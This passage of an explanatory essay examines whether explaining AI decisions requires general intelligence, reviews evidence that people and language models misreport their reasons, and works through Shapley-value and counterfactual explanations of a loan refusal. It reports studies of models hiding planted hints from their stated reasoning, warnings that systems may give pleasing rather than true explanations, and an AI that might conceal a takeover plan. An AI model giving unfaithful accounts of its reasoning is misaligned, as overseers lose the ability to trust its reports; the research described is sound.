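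Dazeley and colleagues still think the car would need a model of the person to interpret her questions. They also warn that a system that learns from people's satisfaction may learn to give pleasing explanations instead of true ones. JGWeissman similarly worried that the general planner might trick people into accepting harmful plans if its programmers defined "useful" badly. A system that knows people well enough to explain things to them could use the same knowledge to mislead them, so meeting this premise would not make its explanations faithful.

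### Whether designers can supply the knowledge once

A system may not need to work out a new way to explain each subject. Karnofsky proposed that a general planner could use one fixed procedure to print its plans in readable form and another to answer questions about their effects. People would study the answers and adjust the program until its plans looked safe. Yudkowsky doubted that fixed procedures could do this for a very general system, because its programmers would not know whether it represented the world in terms of atoms, quantum fields or something nobody had thought of.

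They also disagreed about the winning entry in Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings. Yudkowsky noted that it blended 107 algorithms, which would make it hard to work out why it made any particular prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for doing that. Neither offered evidence about what the developers had used. Either way, an interface for developers who understand the algorithms can leave out much more than one for viewers.

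Language models have since made it easier to build an explainer once and use it repeatedly. *ECHO Enhancing Conversational Explainable AI through Tool Augmented Language Models* describes a system that uses a language model to answer questions about other AI models. The system has tools for different types of explanation. When a user asks a question, it proposes a plan that combines some of these tools and then carries it out. A bank could in principle connect its narrow lending program to such an explainer.

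This would defeat one version of the argument's conclusion. The system that makes a decision does not have to be the one that explains it, so the bank does not need a generally intelligent program to judge loans. But someone or something that knows about more than the decision itself still has to connect the decision's causes with the person's question. With Google Maps, the designers supplied that knowledge. When an engineer reads a raw list of fourteen factors, the engineer supplies it. In a system like ECHO, it comes partly from the people who built the tools and partly from a language model that learned from text about a vast range of subjects. If the questions are open-ended and no human is available to help, a machine has to have that knowledge, and the knowledge has to be very broad.

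### Broad competence and general intelligence

A system may have very broad knowledge without having general intelligence. Science journalists explain research in dozens of fields without being able to carry it out, and tennis commentators explain shots they could not play. Explaining a decision afterwards may well take less ability than making it. An explainer has to understand questions and find relevant causes, but it does not need to be able to run a company or direct a research programme.

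Sometimes, though, explaining a decision takes much of the same expertise as making it. Yudkowsky imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer. In 2012 he could say that people wouldn't even be able to verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Specialised programs now predict the folding of many proteins, so a person could use one to help check that step. But an explainer with no grasp of biochemistry still could not pick out the features of the protein that matter or say why they should affect a tumour. An explainer would also have to keep learning, because new subjects keep appearing and one with fixed knowledge would gradually fall behind.

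How far this argument supports the premise depends on what general intelligence means. If it means reasoning and learning competently across most domains, a system that could explain any decision to anyone would come close to having it, since AI systems make decisions in most domains. If it means matching people at everything they do, including physical work and long projects, the premise is unsupported, because nobody has shown that answering questions requires that much.

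The argument is therefore most convincing when it concludes only that an open-ended explainer would have to be broadly competent. It also implies nothing about how soon such a system could exist. Someone who believes that current language models already have general intelligence could accept every premise and conclude that engineers have met the requirement. They would still have to show that such a model can explain its own outputs accurately, since general intelligence could be necessary for this but not sufficient.

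### The record of AI-complete tasks

Saying that open-ended explanation needs general intelligence amounts to calling it AI-complete, a label people have applied too freely in the past. Erik Mueller used it for daydreaming in his 1987 dissertation, where he wrote that solving any one problem in artificial intelligence would solve all the others. Other researchers applied it to computer vision, natural language understanding and dealing with unexpected circumstances in any real-world task. Many websites relied on a similar idea when they asked visitors to prove they were human by reading distorted letters.

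Machine translation is the best case for a sceptic. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, acknowledged that automatic translations had become much better, though he still described the systems as aids for human editors, who had been correcting machine output for over half a century. By 2024 he and his colleagues listed machine translation, along with satellite navigation and search engines, among the tools that people use happily without needing explanations. Much of this progress came from systems that could only translate and did not have general intelligence, yet were useful to huge numbers of people despite their imperfections.

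The history of computer vision is more mixed. Specialised neural networks learned to classify photographs very well, but they too could do nothing else. Świechowski (2022), in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, illustrated what they lacked with a picture of a lunar crater. A hollow with shadows on one side looks much like a bump with shadows on the other. If the time of day were written on the picture, a person might notice it, work out the direction of the sun and tell which it was. Świechowski thought the same model was unlikely to learn both to classify the image and to interpret the writing on it. Models that handle both images and text can now read writing in a photograph and reason from it. They can do this because they also learned language and a good deal about the world, so they are not specialised vision systems.

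The record therefore does not refute the idea that some tasks need general intelligence. Narrow systems mastered restricted versions of vision and translation, while more general systems handled the more open-ended versions. The expert systems of the 1980s also handled restricted problems, but failed in situations outside the context their rules were written for. The record does count against the assumption that partial solutions to a task have little practical value. If explanation is similar, useful explanations for particular fields could arrive long before open-ended ones, or without them.

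This interpretation would allow a defender of the label to dismiss every success of a narrow system as a restricted version of the task, so that no evidence could count against it. Anyone who calls open-ended explanation AI-complete should therefore be able to describe a counterexample in advance, such as a system that could answer unforeseen questions about decisions in medicine, law, engineering and many other fields, for experts and laypeople alike, but could not reason or learn competently about those fields in any other task. Language models are not a counterexample, because the models that are good at explanation are also good at programming, translation and mathematics. They are only weak evidence for the argument, though, since all of these abilities may result from training on the same vast range of text.

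### Whether general intelligence depends on explaining

Several writers argue the converse, that general intelligence requires the ability to explain. Świechowski argues that any entity with general intelligence should be able to justify its decisions much as people do, though he notes that people sometimes cannot and instead attribute a decision to instinct or intuition. Nirenburg counts the abilities to understand, learn and explain among the core properties that an artificial intelligent system should have.

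Even if every generally intelligent system must be able to explain its decisions, it does not follow that explaining requires general intelligence. Some narrower systems might be able to explain their decisions too, just as many people who are not surgeons can tie knots, a skill every surgeon needs.

Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, gives the most detailed argument for the converse. He considers a learner without a teacher in a world so large that it can never encounter every combination of things. His hypothesis is that such a learner can become general only by generating explanations, and it has three parts:

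- A good explanation of anything refers to the relations among its parts and between it and its surroundings, especially causal relations.
- A learner facing something new has to start from very little, and needs reasoning to form its initial knowledge and then improve it.
- The learner must be able to inspect its own knowledge and its earlier learning, which means representing them explicitly enough to analyse and reuse.

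For example, a robot that finds a drawer stuck learns little by recording the failure. If it works out that a catch is holding the drawer shut, it can release the catch and look for one on the next drawer that sticks. Thórisson concludes that general machine intelligence requires explicit representations of causes and some capacity to reflect on its own knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are already generally intelligent, unless the models have formed such representations in training.

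Thórisson discusses explanations that a learner produces for its own use, and he expressly sets aside explaining thoughts and actions to others. The robot could have an excellent causal model of the drawer but no way to tell anyone about it. His hypothesis therefore does not imply that a generally intelligent system could answer people's questions, let alone that only such a system could.

The physicist David Deutsch's view is closer to the original argument. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He thinks this ability to create explanations distinguishes people from other animals and from existing computer programs, and that an artificial general intelligence would need it too. On this view, a machine that could explain anything would have general intelligence almost by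 definition.

But the explanations that interest Deutsch are new theories about the world, such as an account of why there are seasons or what makes stars shine. The loan applicant needs someone to find out which facts led to her refusal and tell her about them in terms she understands, which doesn't take a new theory. People could ask endless questions of this kind without any of the answers requiring a scientific discovery. Deutsch's view would support the original argument only if some reasonable questions about AI decisions required new theories, and if there were no limit to the theories they might require. It is plausible that some questions about large neural networks require new theories, since researchers are still discovering how these networks work. The claim that there is no limit is much harder to defend, because a system could discover a great deal about neural networks without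 being able to explain everything else.

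## Whether general ability brings accurate self-explanation

General intelligence may not be enough for open-ended explanation, even if it is necessary. People can reason about almost anything and put their reasons into words, yet psychologists have repeatedly found them giving reasons that had little to do with what they did.

### How people misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected much of the evidence and added experiments of their own. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it might have.

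In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The researchers expected one pair, "ocean" and "moon", to make the students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

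People also credit the wrong causes. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked participants to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people did not think of this until Maier casually set a cord moving. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless as a hint. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had helped.

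Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what cause seems plausible, rather than remembering how they reached their decision. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a file about an applicant for a post as a crisis counsellor, and the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

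For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the effects readers reported had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, but outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is also useful for judging AI.

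The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the students may have been right that something else influenced them more than the word pairs did. Critics later objected to the statistics in the job-application study, and a reanalysis found signs that the readers had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The experiments still show that a sincere and articulate answer can be wrong without the speaker noticing, though they do not prove that people never know their reasons.

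Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to report accurately when they had learned explicit rules for a decision, as university admissions officers have. A loan officer could probably describe the bank's written criteria well, but might not know that the order of the applications had affected her judgement.

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In these "split-brain" patients, each half sees only the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken. His left hand, which the right half of the brain controls, chose a shovel. The speaking half had not seen the snow,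 but the patient readily explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Very few people have had this operation, and their brains are unusual, but the researchers knew the real cause of the choice and knew that the speaking half had no access to it.

Peter Norvig, when he was Google's research director, used this kind of finding to question the value of explainable AI. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he argued that people decide first and then generate an explanation, which may not be the true one. He said AI might do the same, with one system trained to decide and another to explain. He gave the example of a loan applicant who is told she was refused because she had too little collateral. She can't tell from this explanation whether the real reason was her skin colour, but someone who examines many of the lender's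 decisions could detect such bias.

Norvig is right that one explanation is poor evidence of fairness. But the unreliability of human explanations is a reason to check explanations, not to dismiss them. Programs are easier to check than people because a tester can rerun a program on the same application with one fact changed. A loan officer given the changed application would remember the first version.

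### When a model's account differs from its process

Language models can now explain most subjects fluently, but their accounts of their own work are less reliable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit, using the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the method taught at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

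Anthropic's proposed reason is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such examples. If so, getting better at explaining arithmetic would not make Claude's explanations of its own method more accurate. Like the students who named Tide, Claude gave an explanation that would be a sensible guess about how someone else reached the answer.

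Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can be inaccurate even though the model produces it while working on the problem. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal steps that matched the written ones. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the method gives better evidence for the steps it finds than for the absence of others.

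Tracing even a short prompt took hours of human effort, so most researchers test stated reasoning without examining the model's internals. In the best-known test, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The models' unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than their faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation can still be unfaithful.

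Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, they acknowledged hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time, but a hint to stay consistent with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

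A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. That is possible, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A user who sees only the answer usually does not learn about the hint.

These percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the models differ by more than the choice of method can explain. Models released in 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, still follow planted hints. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mention the hints they follow, although the older and less capable GPT-5 mentioned them fairly often. Part of the reason could be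 that OpenAI shows only a summary of its models' reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, so the problem is not limited to artificial tests with planted hints. For example, a model sometimes gave the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supported it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful.

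### How much a self-explanation tells an observer

An explanation can omit an influence and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer to predict its other answers. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first would conclude about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

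(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations were misleading overall.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly drawn from real data about health, income and business. Every model's explanations helped, correcting between 11% and 37% of the observing models' wrong predictions. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observing models made the wrong prediction.

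One misleading explanation came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, killing the men again. This suggests that the explanation concealed a bias, but Mayne and colleagues did not find this to be the usual pattern. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education was associated with more misleading explanations, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference.

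Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models explain themselves better. Scores rose steadily with size in one family of open models, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.87) between a model's size and its success at editing a text so that its own answer about the text would change. But a model may need only a good grasp of the task to do this. Any competent reader could guess that replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change a model's verdict on a film review.

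This is why Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders is useful. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison between a model's own explanations and those written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more helpful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information that an outside model lacks. It does not show that models inspect their own workings, since the same training could have taught a model both to decide by age and to mention age in its explanations.

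### Whether models can observe their own states

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mind that others lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed evidence on whether language models have it. In one study, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgements matched the probabilities they assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

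Some apparent self-knowledge is ordinary inference from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models had to report their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random their output is. They tended to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same text could estimate the temperature just as well.

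Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out such inference by changing a model's internal state directly. To find the pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters, he subtracted the model's internal activity on ordinary text from its activity on text in capitals. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. They reported it immediately, before writing anything they could have inferred it from.

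Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have invented further details about what the injected thoughts were like. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no such ability in eight smaller models, though it cautions that this does not settle what the largest models can do.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigated where this ability comes from, using models with public weights. Before its final stages of training, Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The finished model detected real injections at a modest rate and gave no false alarms. In another model, this change came when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, but not when they trained it only to imitate good ones. When the researchers disabled the part of Gemma's internal activity that makes it refuse requests, its detection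 rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. How well a model reports on itself therefore depends on details of its training that have little to do with how much it knows.

Even reliable detection would fall well short of explaining a decision. Noticing a thought about bread doesn't require knowing what caused it, let alone knowing which facts caused a loan refusal. Nisbett and Wilson drew this distinction for people, who know much about what they are thinking and feeling but may have no access to the process that produced those thoughts and feelings.

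### Training models to describe themselves

If models don't automatically learn to explain themselves accurately, developers may be able to train them to do so. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) answered questions about a model by experiment and used the results as training examples. For instance, they gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a hint, removed the hint, and recorded whether and how its answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results. In another task, the copy had to predict the effect of replacing part of the model's internal activity with activity from a different sentence. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B.

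| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Exactly right about removing a hint | Exactly right about replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model did very poorly at both tasks, even though it could use whatever access it had to itself. Training helped a lot, and a model learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it.

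A third task tested general ability more directly. Models had to describe what kind of text activated particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times larger, did worse than a trained copy of the small model, particularly on patterns unlike those in its training. A slightly older model the same size as the copy did about as well as the copy. Accuracy seems to depend on how closely the explainer's internal activity resembles that of the model it explains, and greater capability did not make up for a poor match.

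This method needs experiments to supply the right answers, so it works only for questions that researchers already know how to test. The trained explainer is also a modified copy of the original model it describes. Li and colleagues advise checking such descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### A second system that runs experiments

A bank does not have to rely on what its model reports about itself. The writer Peter McCluskey has proposed that other AI systems, fairly specialised and well vetted, should do most of the explaining. They would vary features of a case that people are likely to care about and check whether the original system's answer changed. McCluskey suggested requiring such explanations by law, as a possible alternative to pausing AI development.

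McCluskey's easier example is a photograph of a leather oak, which a system has to classify as a bush or a tree. Changing one pixel at a time and rerunning the system would produce a list of effects too long to read. McCluskey asked the language model GPT-4 for better features to vary, and it suggested the plant's height, trunk diameter, branch structure and leaf structure. He had thought of height and species himself, because species helps to predict how tall a plant will grow and leather oaks do not usually exceed ten feet. If the system's answer changes from "tree" to "bush" when the plant looks shorter, but stays the same when the leaves change, a person has learned something true about how the system classified the plant.

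In this method, GPT-4 uses its broad knowledge to suggest what to test, and the experiment determines whether the suggestion was right. It does not need any insight into the classifier. A poor suggestion would usually only waste a test, but an explainer that never thought of the real cause would miss it. The experiments may also be hard to run. A taller plant in a photograph may look different in other ways, so McCluskey hoped for an automatic way to find the system's own estimate of the height. He added that the answer might depend on context, such as whether someone had just asked the system about Christmas trees.

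The harder example is an advanced AI's answer to the question "do you plan to take over the world?" The answer could depend on whether the AI expects to succeed, was recently asked to try, or has an understanding of morality that forbids it. None of these is a feature of the question, so slightly changing the wording would reveal little. GPT-4's suggestions were also less useful here, because McCluskey could not see how to realistically alter the features it proposed in an experiment. These included the system's programming, lack of ambition and ethical constraints.

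A deeper difficulty is that the AI may always answer "no", either because it has no such plan or because it has one and thinks it unwise to admit it. The method relies on changes in the output, so it cannot distinguish these two cases if the output never changes. With the leather oak, by contrast, the system has no obvious reason to hide its classification, and people can see when the classification changes.

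McCluskey would rather test the AI by altering its belief about its chances of success inside the system and asking the question again. Lindsey's injections show that researchers can alter some internal states, but adding the concept of bread is much easier than finding and changing a specific belief about world conquest. Developers might wrongly claim to have found the belief. An AI convinced it would succeed might also try, which McCluskey thought would at least be safer during a test than at an unexpected time. He gave his own proposal only a lukewarm endorsement.

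### Communicating well and knowing the causes

Being able to communicate an explanation is different from having access to the causes of a decision. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had complete access to the rules it had used but could do little more than recite them. The split-brain patient could communicate well but had no access to the snowy scene that had guided his left hand. General intelligence helps with communication, but it can make explanations more misleading when access is poor, because a more intelligent explainer can invent a more convincing reason.

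General intelligence could still help a system find the causes of its decisions by letting it experiment on itself, which people mostly can't do. A capable model with access to copies of itself could remove the hint, alter the applicant's income or change the order of the options, and then report what happened. It wouldn't need to introspect. This would work best for narrow questions about particular inputs, and a narrower program could run many of the same tests. The model would also have to report the results honestly, which neither intelligence nor access to copies guarantees.

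## The main kinds of partial explanation, worked on one loan refusal

Most partial explanations come from changing a model's inputs and calculating how the output changes, but different calculations answer different questions. This section uses a small invented model so that readers can check every answer by hand.

Suppose the bank scores each applicant on three facts and lends to anyone who reaches 620:

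score = 600 + 2 × (income in £1,000s − 40) − 3 × (debt ratio in % − 30) + 10 × (years of credit history − 5)

The applicant earns £35,000, spends 40% of her income on debt payments (her debt ratio), and has seven years of credit history. Her income takes 10 points off the starting score of 600, her debt ratio takes off another 30, and her credit history adds 20. She scores 580, which is 40 points too low.

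### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output, measured from a baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses a definition in which the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, such as the average. In this example, the baseline is an average applicant with an income of £40,000, a debt ratio of 30% and five years of credit history, who scores 600. The real applicant scores 20 points less, and her shares are −10 for income, −30 for debt ratio and +20 for credit history.

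These shares are easy to calculate because the model simply adds up a contribution from each input. When the effect of one input depends on another, somebody has to decide how to divide their joint effect. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee used it to create SHAP, now one of the most popular explanation methods, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

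To calculate Shapley values for the loan, start with the average applicant and replace her facts with the real applicant's, one at a time. Note how much the score changes when income is replaced, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average. For an input i, the formula is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and S is a set of inputs that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant, who has the real applicant's values for the inputs in S and the average applicant's values for the rest. The sum covers every possible S, and the fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

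Now suppose the bank also takes 20 points off anyone who earns less than £40,000 and has a debt ratio over 35%. The real applicant meets both conditions, so her score falls to 560. The average applicant meets neither and still scores 600. If we change the average applicant's income and debt ratio to the real applicant's one at a time, the second change triggers the penalty, whichever order we use.

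| Order of replacement | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before debt ratio | −10 | −50 | +20 | −40 |
| Debt ratio before income | −30 | −30 | +20 | −40 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | −20 | −40 | +20 | −40 |

Income comes before debt ratio in half of the orders, so income and debt ratio each receive −10 of the penalty. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, derived the same equal split for loan refusals from first principles. Their method requires the score of every mixed applicant, which means eight scores for three inputs and about a million for 20. They still consider a million scores practical.

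The equal split is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to how much the applicant could gain. Income's share is only −20, yet if she earned £40,000, she would avoid the whole penalty and score 30 points more.

The shares also depend on how the bank divides information into inputs. In one of Nair and colleagues' simulated refusals, three overlapping measures of late payments received 31%, 17% and 29% of the gap, while the age of the applicant's credit record received 27%. When the researchers treated the three measures as a single input, late payments received 76%. A lender that listed the measures separately could make late payments look only slightly more important than the age of the record.

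### Ranked reasons and the choice of baseline

Refusal letters usually list a few main reasons instead of points. A bank can produce such a list by calculating each factor's share and sorting the results. When the woman is compared with the average applicant, her debt ratio counts against her most, followed by her income. Her credit history counts in her favour, so it is not a reason for the refusal.

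The bank might instead compare her with the best possible values, say an income of £100,000, no debts and 15 years of credit history. She then loses 130 points for income, 120 for debt ratio and 80 for credit history. Income now comes first, and her credit history counts against her instead of helping her, although neither she nor the model has changed. The ranking also depends on what the bank treats as the best possible income. If it chose £90,000, she would lose only 110 points for income, and debt ratio would come first again.

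According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly compare applicants with values at or near the maximum, though a median would arguably be more reasonable. Credit scores are explained in a similar way. VantageScore's *Did You Know* (2018) tells consumers that the reasons printed beside a score show why it was not higher, so even someone with 825 points out of 850 may read that they have too many credit inquiries. The scoring company FICO gives a similar account in myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*. Such reasons are a fair answer to someone who asks why her score is not perfect, but the refused applicant asked why she did not pass.

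The average applicant is not an ideal comparison either, because she scores 600 and the bank would refuse her too. The first set of shares therefore explains why the real applicant scored below average, not why the bank refused her. Comparing her with people who only just passed is more relevant to the refusal. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the consumer finance regulator, lets them compare the applicant either with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants.

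Even people who only just passed can differ a great deal. Someone with £40,000, 30% and seven years scores exactly 620, and so does someone with £55,000, 35% and five and a half years. The woman's main problem is her debt ratio if she is compared with the first person, but her income if she is compared with the second.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) measured how often the choice of baseline changes the main reason given for a refusal. The researchers trained a model on simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five simulations. They explained each refusal against two baselines drawn from the applicants who had narrowly passed: a random 50, and the 50 most similar to the refused applicant. The main reason differed between the two baselines in 32% of cases. Replacing the trained model with the true formula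 behind the simulated data changed the main reason in only about 7%, so the choice of baseline affected it far more often than the model's errors did.

In Sudjianto and Burakov's most extreme example, an applicant had a seriously late account and was using 53% of her credit limit. Late payments were easily the main reason when they compared her with the random group, whose members also used 53% of their limits on average. When they compared her with the most similar applicants, who had all paid late too but used only 27% of their limits, the main reason became her use of credit. Both answers are correct, and they leave the choice between them to the lender's policy.

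Some baselines are harder to defend. A programmer might set every missing input to zero, which here describes a person with no income, no debts and no credit history. That person would score 560, and the applicant's shares would be +70, −120 and +70, so her below-average income would appear to be a strength. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that zero can be an arbitrary value. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) found that, on real German credit data, baselines of zero or the average usually gave results that conflicted with those of the other methods it tested.

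Other versions of the Shapley value fill in missing inputs with values that tend to accompany the known ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* also shows that these versions can give a share to an input the model does not use. The applicant's postcode might receive a share because it is correlated with income. That could interest someone studying who gets loans, but it would mislead an applicant who wanted to know what the bank had counted against her.

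Mathematics cannot determine which baseline to use. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy certain conditions, including that the shares add up correctly and that an input's share never falls if the model changes to depend on it more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a treatment of missing inputs has already been chosen. Choosing the baseline is part of posing the question, so whoever chooses it partly determines the shares.

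### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant something that shares and ranked reasons don't, a change that would have been enough to get the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who learns that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. A program finds such an explanation by searching for a small change to the inputs that reverses the decision.

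The woman needs 40 more points. With her other facts unchanged, she would have passed with any one of these:

- a debt ratio of about 26.7% instead of 40%
- an income of £55,000 instead of £35,000
- 11 years of credit history instead of seven.

A combination of smaller changes can also work, such as an income of £40,000 with a debt ratio of 30%. Each of these options is sufficient, but none is necessary. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing methods look for one type of sufficient reason. An applicant who hears only about income might wrongly conclude that she has no chance without a raise.

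Many methods report whichever change is smallest, but that requires a way to compare pounds with years. The raise is a smaller change than the four-year wait if £10,000 of income counts as one year of credit history, but a larger one if £4,000 does. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that the usual methods base this conversion on how widely each input varies in the training data. Two lenders with different customers could therefore give the same person different advice.

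A change helps the applicant only if it is practical for her. To reach a debt ratio of 26.7%, she would have to cut her yearly payments from £14,000 to about £9,300, which may be possible if she is about to finish paying off a car. Waiting four years takes no effort but is useless if she needs the money now. The bank doesn't know which of these is realistic, and Barocas and colleagues point out that finding out would mean prying into her health, family and plans. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals. With three inputs, the bank can give her one counterfactual for each, but it could not do that with a hundred.

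Even an accurate counterfactual can be bad advice, because in real life inputs change together. The £55,000 figure assumes that her debt ratio stays at 40%, so her debt payments would have to rise with her income. If she got a raise and her payments stayed at £14,000, her ratio would fall, and she would pass with an income of about £43,400. The bank would have told her to earn another £20,000 a year when about £8,400 was enough.

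The applicant could also lower her score by trying to reduce her debts. If she pays off and closes her oldest account without being told that credit history matters, the bank counts only four years of history and she loses 30 points. Barocas and colleagues warn about this risk, and about the risk that the lender will retrain its model before she reapplies. They mention a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that lenders should honour a counterfactual as a promise.

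A lender can also choose a counterfactual that suits itself. If a score of 620 qualifies an applicant only for an expensive loan and 680 qualifies them for a cheaper one, an applicant told only how to reach 620 may never learn that the cheaper loan exists.

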